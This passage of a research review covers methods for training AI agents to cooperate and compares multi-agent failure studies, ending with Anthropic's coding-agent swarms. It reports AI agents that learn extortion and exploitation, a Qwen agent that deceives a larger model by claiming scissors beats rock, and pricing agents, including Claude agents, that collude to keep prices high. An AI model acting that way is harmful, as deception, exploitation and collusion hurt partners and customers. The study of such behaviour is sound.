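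Weis and colleagues tested a standard actor-critic method and a new one called predictive policy improvement. The new method begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies. Unlike the pretraining of a language model, this stage consists entirely of interaction between agents. The agent then chooses action a after history x with probability:

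π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β Q(x, a))

Here p(a | x) is the network's prediction of what the agent will do, and Q(x, a) is the average reward after action a when the network simulates the next 15 rounds. The constant β determines how far the agent departs from the prediction. The researchers set β to 0.01, so a 10-point lead in Q multiplies an action's odds by e^0.1, or about 1.11, which would raise its probability from 50% to 52.5%.

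These small improvements add up over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents play 20,000 new games with the improved policy, and the researchers retrain the network from scratch on all the games so far. The network then predicts slightly better play, which the formula improves again.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another, in results averaged over ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues explain this by a chain of effects and tested each link separately:

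1. **Varied partners teach adaptation.** The researchers trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise how a partner was playing and to switch to the best reply within the game.
2. **Adaptation can be exploited.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, since its partner would adapt to whatever rewards it offered. It earned about 0.9 points a round, and the actor-critic version earned about 1.25, more than the 1 point available from full cooperation.
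3. **Mutual exploitation leads to cooperation.** They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more during the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change.

The last link was weaker with the actor-critic method. Those pairs also moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection.

Two ablations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only with another learning agent, without the fixed strategies. In the other, they trained with both kinds of partner, but at the start of the game they received either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or a marker showing that the partner was another learner. This removed the need to infer whom they were playing, so they had no reason to develop the adaptability that the explanation depends on.

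For predictive policy improvement, the first ablation also replaced the pretraining games with random moves, so it cannot separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the later partners. The actor-critic agents had no pretraining and also defected, which suggests that varied partners have an effect independent of pretraining.

These agents were small recurrent networks with an internal state of 128 numbers, and they played one game with two possible actions. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, described them as LLM agents and presented the method as a blueprint for business systems. Meulemans told the site that developers could get the same effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, but Weis and colleagues did not test GRPO or a language model.

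The idea could apply to language models, because they already adapt during a conversation. But business agents often know whose agent they are dealing with, and in the second ablation, agents that knew their partner from the start learned to defect.

### What ordinary training does to language models

Researchers had already trained language models in games with conflicting interests. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) describes an experiment in which models negotiated with copies of themselves and were then trained to imitate their best games. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold under cooperative, competitive and mixed rewards, and the trained models also did better when negotiating with people. Gains that large require a very low starting score, so much of the improvement may have been in basic negotiating skill.

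Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether training makes models less cooperative. They used three repeated two-player games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make it harder for models to recognise. In another, players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages. Two agents divide 10 coins in each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. After exchanging messages, both propose how many coins they want. An agent that asks for p₁ coins when its partner asks for p₂ receives:

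10 × p₁ / max(10, p₁ + p₂)

If all 10 coins always go to the agent that values them more, that agent earns 100 points in the round and its partner earns nothing. The winning hand changes from round to round, so each agent averages 50. If both always ask for all 10 coins, they get 5 each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. The agent with the losing hand therefore gains 5 points by asking for all the coins, while its partner loses 50.

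Piche and colleagues first used ordinary GRPO, training each agent on its own reward as it played a copy of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other their hands and then asked for every coin anyway.

This further training therefore removed the cooperative habits that language models have after ordinary post-training. Greedy behavior earned more against a partner that did not retaliate, even though nobody rewarded the models for harming their partners.

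### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then changed how the trainer scores actions, adapting a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training uses only A₁(t), the agent's own advantage at round t. The new method replaces it with:

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

The sum covers the earlier rounds k, A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that β and γ are both 1 and that an action has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the agent has done well so far and its earlier advantages add up to 3, the action scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and training makes it more likely. If they add up to −3, the action scores −2.5 and becomes less likely. So the agent learns to help its partner when the game has gone well for the agent and to stop helping when it has gone badly, much like tit-for-tat.

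The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The "summed rewards" agents were trained with GRPO on both players' total reward.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Ordinary GRPO | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Ordinary GRPO | 17.5 | 50.6 |
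| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary GRPO | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but a greedy partner took nearly three times as much as they did. This vulnerability is the practical objection to training one side's agent on a shared reward. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against greedy partners. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated, so they were more cooperative with partners that would retaliate than with generous ones.

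A harder test is to train a new agent to beat a frozen one. After about 50 training steps, a Qwen agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy did better.

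When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to reciprocate, it played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using three random seeds for each. The table shows the average rewards when the agents played one another.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
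|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against older versions of the agent | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The last row is also relevant to the Google result, because these agents became greedy even though they used an ordinary score and met older versions of themselves as well as the current one. Older versions are far less varied than random fixed strategies, so the experiment does not refute the idea of a mixed group, but it does suggest that modest variety is not enough.

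Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight main training runs ended with greedy agents. When they applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed and the model began to produce malformed text. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, though afterward the agent needs only its own prompt. A developer has these advantages when its agents play copies or simulated partners, but a competitor is unlikely to provide them.

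Games with more players and hidden roles may need other changes to the reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that rewarding models only for winning did not reliably teach them to read other players, because the final result is a sparse and noisy signal. Adding rewards for reading and influencing other players improved the models' play. A model that can influence votes helps its team win, but it isn't necessarily a good partner.

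### Exploiting a partner that is still learning

Piche and colleagues tested resistance to exploitation in agents whose weights were fixed. An agent that keeps learning from its interactions faces a further danger, because its partner can influence what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this with Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, and each earned 1.00 point per round. The researchers then replaced one of them with a "shaper", which saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after its partner had updated several times.

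The shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its partner earned 0.10, less than the partner would have earned from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often early in training, then cut back while its partner kept cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues had found the same kind of extortion in small networks. The published experiments pair one shaper with one ordinary learner, so they do not show whether two language-model shapers would push each other towards cooperation.

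The same technique can help both sides if the shaper has a different goal. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's most rewarding outcome, both agents cooperated and the ordinary learner's reward rose to 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. Piche and colleagues encountered the same weakness when only one player received a shared reward.

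### Harm to people outside the game

In all these games, only the players gain or lose, but in markets, customers are affected too. Two competing shops face a prisoner's dilemma over prices, since both profit if both charge more, but each gains by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, they fix prices and customers pay more. Observers have also seen price fixing among Claude agents. VentureBeat used two pricing algorithms in a race to the bottom as its example of the failure that cooperation training should prevent, but that race lowers prices for customers.

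The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), which describes a planned research project, raises the general objection that agents can each serve their user faithfully and still make deals that hurt everyone else. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in this field, also warns that the ability to understand other agents can help an agent deceive and manipulate them as well as cooperate with them.

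Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show how training can produce such harm. They used GRPO to train small language models to set prices in a simulated market with two firms, and varied the rival each model trained against. One rival played tit-for-tat with prices. Another, the "cheater", undercut the monopoly price in about half the periods unless a costly price war deterred it.

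After training, each agent set prices against a copy of itself. To test whether the agents enforced high prices, Tran and Yu duplicated the running market, forced one agent in the duplicate to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other agent's next price in the two markets. The table shows results from the first training run of Qwen3-0.6B in each condition. On both indices, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

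| Rival in training | Price index | Profit index | Share of the price cut that the other agent matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.12 | −1.69 | 0% |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Cheater, with credit for immediate profit only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 3% |

Agents trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to undercut, but they did not respond when a rival undercut them. Agents trained against the cheater matched the cut, which made undercutting unprofitable. Nobody had told either pair to collude. The two pairs charged almost the same prices and earned the same profits, so the difference between them appeared only after the forced price cut.

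The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of the nine training runs against the cheater, and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. The models were also very small, and the market was simple. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning algorithms that do not use language models also learned to collude in some runs, so the problem is not limited to language models.

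Customers did best in Tran and Yu's table when agents trained against a copy of themselves, the approach that made Piche's agents greedy, or when they received credit only for immediate profit. In both cases, prices were close to the competitive level. The only trained agents in the table that charged at least the monopoly price were those that faced tit-for-tat or the cheater and also received credit for later profits. Whether learned cooperation is desirable therefore depends on whom it harms.

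The methods of Meulemans, Weis, Piche and Garcia Segura cannot make this distinction, because they use only the players' rewards. In the Advantage Alignment formula, for example, a rival's price cut would lower the agent's advantage, and the added term would then discourage actions that help the rival. The agent would learn to punish undercutting, as cartels do to keep prices high.

A developer could subtract the harm to outsiders from the reward. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that fixed fines, unlike damages, do not grow with the size or duration of an overcharge, and a penalty used in training would need to grow with both. Someone would also have to identify the people affected and measure their losses. This is feasible in a simulated market, where the program records what customers pay, but much harder in an open-ended negotiation.

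In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating cooperation from collusion. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated from economic theory. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices in a market with two firms. With a prompt that emphasised competition, the rational agent charged the competitive price, the moral agent charged much less and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o came close to the monopoly price, while the moral agent set the lowest prices of the three.

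The moral agent's training does not clearly explain its low prices. If "everyone" means the two firms, asking what would happen if everyone charged a high price favours charging one, since both firms would profit. The training examples came from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which have no customers. The model may have drawn on a broader idea of fairness from its earlier training, but a developer could not count on this in other markets. Even the moral agent charged more than the competitive price when the prompt encouraged collusion.

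## Training for partners the model has not met

Agents that train together can develop conventions that don't work with other partners. In real use, an agent's partners are often people or agents from another developer, so *Large Language Models over Networks* describes cooperation that carries over to new partners as a more pressing goal than training fixed teams. Most methods for this come from reinforcement learning with small neural networks in games. Only a few groups have tried anything similar with language models.

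Hu and colleagues found such habits in 2020 in agents that had learned the card game Hanabi through self-play. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". These agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with agents from other runs.

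### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest average reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises this instead:

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling, and E is the average over all symmetries. In practice, the trainer gives each agent its own random labels in every game, so a habit such as "red means play" stops working.

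In a three-lever version of the lever game, matching on lever A or B scores 1 point and matching on lever C scores 0.9. A and B differ only in name, so relabelling can swap them, but it cannot swap C with either.

| Policy of both players | Self-play score | Other-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.5 |
| A or B at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In self-play, "always A" scores higher than "always C". Under other-play, the partner's A becomes B half the time, so "always A" scores only 0.5 and C is the best choice. If each player chooses A or B with total probability s, the other-play score is s²/2 + 0.9(1 − s)², which is highest when s is 0. C would still be the best choice if its reward were anything above 0.5.

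Other-play changes the agents' objective, but they can still get stuck while learning. Against a partner that pulls all three levers equally often, pulling A gives an average reward of 0.33 and pulling C gives 0.30. A simple learner could therefore come to favour A and B and end up with 0.5, much like the learners in the climbing game. Hu and colleagues' agents avoided this in the ten-lever version, where they settled on the distinct lever in results averaged over 30 runs.

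Hu and colleagues also prove that if one developer uses other-play, the partner's developer can do no better than to use it too. The developers don't have to exchange models, but they must agree on the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that actions have no meaningful labels, which is rarely true of language.

For Hanabi, the researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

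| Training | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Combining card prediction with other-play worked best. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards.

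Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The agents' training differed in other ways, so other-play may not explain the whole gap.

Relabelling cannot remove every private convention. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after the colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example where two players choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Both policies are optimal under other-play, but a player that repeats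 will not match one that switches.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning deals with hidden meanings more directly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to interpret past moves as though they came from a fixed policy π₀, while assuming that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The agent values an action a as follows:

Q(a) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) [ R(s, a) + V₁(s, a) ]

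Here h is what the agent has seen, and B₀(s | h) is the probability of situation s if π₀ had produced all the earlier moves. R is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the average later reward under π₁. If π₀ acts at random, a partner's choice of move carries no hidden message, but the agent can still use any fact the move reveals, such as the colour of a card.

The researchers tested this on the Cat and Dog game, which Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models. An Alice who acts at random would turn on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the light and declines to guess. Alice expects this and removes the wall. Agents from ten separate runs all earned 5 when paired with one another, while self-play agents earned 10 in about half of the pairings and lost 10 in the rest.

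Unlike ordinary joint training, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy, apart from errors in learning. A developer can also bring conventions back in a predictable way by repeating the process, using each trained policy as the next π₀. At the second level, for example, an agent assumes its partner has been making sensible moves and sharing useful facts.

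The table shows average Hanabi scores. The last column uses a bot that imitates records of human games.

| Training | With itself | With other runs | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents did well with one another but poorly with the imitator, so a high cross-play score between runs of one method is weak evidence of how well agents will play with other kinds of partner. Off-belief learning did much better, but its score also fell by seven points when the partner changed.

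The method guarantees a single solution only when players take turns. If they act at the same time, the trainer has to impose an artificial order on their moves. In the three-lever game, the second player would assume that the first had chosen at random and would prefer A or B to C. The first player would expect this and do the same. They would have no way to choose between A and B, so they would average 0.5, while players trained with other-play can score 0.9.

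Both rules are hard to apply to language models. Nobody can list all the symmetries of an open-ended conversation, and many of its labels are useful. With a random π₀, a model trained by off-belief learning would ignore even a plain statement such as "it's a cat", because a random speaker would say it just as often about a dog. The coordination-friendly definitions that Hayler and colleagues put in prompts are closer to a practical version, since they discourage arbitrary conventions without making the model ignore ordinary language.

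### Shared attention and distilled decisions

Removing private habits is not enough when no option stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Self-play agents succeed every time with their training partner but only at chance with others. Other-play agents do no better than chance with any partner.

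The MATE method adds shared attention to other-play. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network was focusing a moment earlier, and training rewards it for focusing on the objects its partner will look at next. Over seven steps, the agents' attention usually converges on one card. The agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their training partner and 82% of the time with agents from other runs.

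The comparison is partly unequal, because the other-play agents could not exchange information during the game. But agents that exchanged attention maps without being trained to focus on objects also stayed at chance, so exchanging information is not enough on its own. In a cooking game, MATE scored 132.2 with agents from other runs, against 116.8 for other-play and 125.3 for a method that encourages more random behaviour. The difference between MATE and the method that encourages random behaviour is within the margin of error.

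MATE's agents are small networks trained from scratch, and the partners in the tests differed only in their random training seed. The method also needs access to the partner's attention map, which a competitor's model would not normally provide. For language models, a closer equivalent might be for an agent to state which file or subtask it is considering before it commits to one.

*Distilling Task-Level Coordination Policies for Generalizable Multi-Agent Cooperation* (ICML 2026) describes a method called SynCoord. Large reasoning models play cooperative games through a fixed set of high-level tools, and small policies are trained on records of the large models' decisions. In cooking and foraging games, the small policies matched policies trained with reinforcement learning in success and efficiency, and took fewer wrong or redundant actions. They also worked in larger layouts and with new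 team compositions without retraining. However, a new combination of agents is a weaker test than a partner that someone else trained.

### Simulated players for a language model

Language models can imitate many kinds of people, so a developer can use them as varied training partners. *CollabBench* (2026) does this in two games, one about finding household objects and one about cooking. Several models played the games with different levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. The researchers grouped similar behaviour, had a model summarise each group as a player profile, and kept the profiles that models could follow consistently. One profile describes an anxious player who keeps asking for confirmation, and another describes a loner who avoids communication.

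They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training, with a variant of GRPO. In the household game, finishing in n steps earned:

exp(−0.025 × max(0, n − 40))

A team that took 60 steps earned 0.61, and one that took 80 earned 0.37. The model also received a small bonus for each message and a larger one when a language model judged its behaviour helpful, trustworthy and empathetic.

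DeepSeek-V3.1 played the partner in the main tests. The table shows household results averaged over the two roles, with the ratings out of 5.

| Agent | Steps needed | Helpfulness | Trustworthiness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 87.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Trained by self-play without profiles | 56.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trained with profiles, rewarded only for efficiency | 56.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
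| Full training | 67.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2, not trained for the game | 65.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Full training improved both speed and ratings, but the model trained by plain self-play was faster, even with the varied players. It largely stopped communicating and treated the job as a single-player game. An agent that can do the chores alone doesn't need to share any convention with its partner, so this game is a poor test of whether private habits cause failure. The ratings also favour talkative agents, because an agent loses up to 2 points when fewer than 15% of its steps are messages.

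The cooking game depends more on teamwork, particularly in a kitchen where each player can reach only part of what the team needs. Each soup is worth 20 points. In that kitchen, training raised the model's score from about 34 to 44, while GPT-5.2 scored about 86. But the cooking tests reused the kitchens and player profiles from training, so they provide little evidence of how well the model works with new partners.

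The study also tested small networks trained only on the cooking game, and their results are better evidence for training with varied partners. Networks trained by self-play averaged 55 and 103 points in the two roles. Those trained with COLE, a method designed for unfamiliar partners, averaged 122 and 149, more than the trained language model's 99 and 102.

Finally, 15 people played the household game with three versions of the Qwen model: the original, the fully trained one and the one rewarded only for efficiency. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the original. People gave the fully trained version the highest ratings and described the efficiency-only version as efficient but cold. These ratings support rewarding considerate behaviour. They don't show that the varied profiles helped, because nobody played with the version trained by self-play.

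### Weighing a partner's advice

A model also needs to decide how far to trust an unfamiliar partner. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) uses a card puzzle as an example. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and a group must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is to turn over U and 9. If an adviser suggests turning over 8, a good collaborator should refuse, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

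Their post-training method adds a second penalty to an ordinary reinforcement learning objective:

task reward − λ₁ D(π, π_ref) − λ₂ D(π, π_cf)

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first penalty keeps the model π close to a reference model, π_ref. The second compares π with π_cf, which is the same model reading the same advice plus a note that the advice will definitely not improve its performance. The model loses reward if the note would change its answer. It can still follow good advice, but it should do so because the reasoning is sound, not just because a partner suggested it.

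Setting the strength of the second penalty, λ₂, to 0.2 worked best. At 0.01, the model did not learn to resist bad advice well, and at 1 it put consistency ahead of solving the task.

Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the card puzzle and on a task in which a group works out the weights of blocks. GPT-4o played every role in the original training dialogues and was the adviser in 100 test dialogues per task. The card score measures accuracy. The block score is the share of correct statements multiplied by the number of statements the group agreed on, out of a possible 37.

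| Training | Blocks, with conversation | Blocks, fixed choices only | Cards, with conversation | Cards, fixed choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Learning from preferences (DPO) | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Partner-aware training | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The partner-aware method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only by adding the second penalty, so the comparison between them is the most useful one. The gain was large on the blocks and moderate on the cards. However, the scores combine cases of good and bad advice, so they do not directly show that the model became better at telling the two apart.

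Nath and Krishnaswamy expect the skill to carry over to unfamiliar partners but did not test this. The adviser was the same model that had written the advice in the training data, and the other collaborators had received similar training. They acknowledge both limits and suggest testing with human advisers and with partners trained in other ways.

### How new the partners were

The table compares the partners that agents had in training with those they met in the tests.

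| Method | Partners in training | Partners in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | Relabelled copies | Agents from other runs, some with different network designs; 20 people |
| Off-belief learning | Copies, with past moves read as random or as those of an earlier level | Agents from other runs and methods; a bot that imitates people |
| MATE | Relabelled copies | Agents from other runs |
| CollabBench | Simulated players with varied profiles | DeepSeek-V3.1 with other profiles in the household game; 15 people |
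| Partner-aware training | GPT-4o as adviser | GPT-4o as adviser |

Of the language-model studies, only CollabBench tested partners that were clearly new. Its household test paired a Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.1, which comes from another company, and its user study used human partners. But DeepSeek-V3.1 was playing characters written by the researchers, which is different from meeting another company's agent with its own training and instructions.

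None of these tests included a partner with a different goal, although an adviser could be wrong and a simulated player could be unhelpful. The mixed pools of partners used for the prisoner's dilemma did involve conflicting interests, but only with small networks in one game.

For a better test, researchers could train a model alongside partners from several developers, then pair it with a model from a developer left out of training. The task should be impossible to finish alone, and the baseline should be a copy of the model given the same amount of self-play instead. Researchers could run this test with downloadable models, first with a shared goal and then with goals that partly conflict.

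## Observations of multi-agent systems in realistic use

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams to find what had gone wrong. The records come from seven frameworks, software packages that give language models roles and pass messages between them. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Amato points out that in many of the best-known systems of this kind, the agents do not learn and the developers fix in advance how they interact. The figures therefore mostly describe general-purpose models with ordinary post-training, working in hand-built teams.

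### Where the failures came from

Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | About 44% | Repeating a finished step; losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Starting a conversation again from the beginning |
| Checking the result | About 24% | Never checking whether the task is complete |

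The largest share of the problem comes from how developers organised the teams, not from the models. Taken at face value, this leaves about a third for coordination training to address, since engineers could fix the design and a model can practise checking results without other agents.

The categories record where a failure appeared, which may not be the best place to fix it. Repeating a finished step counts as a design failure, but a model with more training on long tasks might notice that it had already done the step. A misunderstanding between two agents may need only a better message format. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats a widely quoted reading of the study, in which 79% of failures come from specification and coordination and not from the base model. In the study's final figures, the first two categories add up to about 76%.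 The reading is misleading with either figure, because training the base model might change how agents coordinate. Cemri and colleagues note that base models are not pretrained to deal with other agents, and they suggest targeted training.

Redesigning a multi-agent system can help without any change to the model's weights. Cemri and colleagues improved results with the same model, and *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an automatic search for better designs. The search started from a small version of MetaGPT, a framework for writing software, and changed its roles, prompts and communication. It scored each design by 1/(1 + F), where F is the number of failures found with Cemri's categories. Success at writing programs rose from 40% to 47% and then 53%, but a third version fell to 30%. Because the score counts labelled failures instead of working programs, a design can score higher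 without producing more working programs. A developer who used these labels as a training reward would face the same risk.

How a team is organised also affects which mistakes it makes. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents estimated probabilities in several arrangements. When they criticised one another's estimates, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents passed on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

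*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined a larger collection of 3,211 failed runs in which agents deliberated together. It attributes the failures less to isolated first errors than to problems with repair, verification and agreement, which suggests that recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding them. The label "anchor-driven recovery failure", which suggests that the group held on to an early answer, applied to 33.2% of the runs. With seven agents, contributions that added little were about three times as common as in the comparison runs (14.7% against 4.4%). If the paper's attribution is right, making each model more accurate on its own would leave much of the problem in place. But the collection contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often groups with the same faults succeed.

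Cemri's teams also had the advantage of a shared orchestrator and workspace, which agents from different companies would lack. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares their failures with those of agents that keep private information and serve different people or organisations. Some failures disappear, because an agent that holds its own context cannot lose a shared history. Others change meaning, because the same act can be loyal to one client and a failure for another. A single "failure" label would then not work as a training reward for both clients' agents.

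### Large groups of coding agents

The frameworks in Cemri's study mostly gave each agent a fixed role. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes larger groups with more freedom. All the agents ran on already trained Claude models, and the researchers did not change the weights.

In the main coding experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted finished work as proposed changes, which the group could merge into the main version of the game.

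Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that the groups merged and how much agents worked on the same files. To score each agent's overlap with others, it took the share of each file's code that other agents had written, then averaged these shares, weighting each file by the share the agent had written itself. An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2, or about 0.13. The score is low because the file that nobody else touched gets most of the weight.

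The share of work that agents merged fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test. With 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both merged a high share of its work and had a relatively large amount of shared code.

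A high merge rate is poor evidence of teamwork unless agents depend on one another's code. It also does not show that the work was good, since all the games were hard to understand and did not run at a speed suited to people.

These results cast some doubt on the emphasis on organisation. Anthropic tried three prompts. One only told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, and the third made one agent chief executive. Changing the prompt made little difference, but changing the model made a large one. However, prompts are only one part of a system's design, and Cemri's categories also cover faults in the surrounding software.

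In another experiment, on a task where agents need little from one another, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. However, the separate agents had to search within the core code, and roughly half of the group's findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

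Only 12 flaws were found by both approaches, so using both found more than either did alone. Agents in the group also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but this experiment did not show it.

### When every agent makes the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, with the same name, although nobody had suggested it. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, and over half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

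Copies of several small models had the same weakness in Sinishaw's one-round games. In Anthropic's examples, this weakness caused problems in a working system. Agents that managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity all kept sending requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

Ordinary training does not discourage copies of a model from choosing the same name. If a name is the best choice for one agent working alone, it earns the same reward however many copies choose it. Joint training could penalise these collisions, but there are easier remedies. A developer can give agents different information or starting times, and Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on shared rules. Anthropic also expects agents to behave less uniformly in practice, because they will come from several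 developers and have different histories.

### Facts that only one member knows

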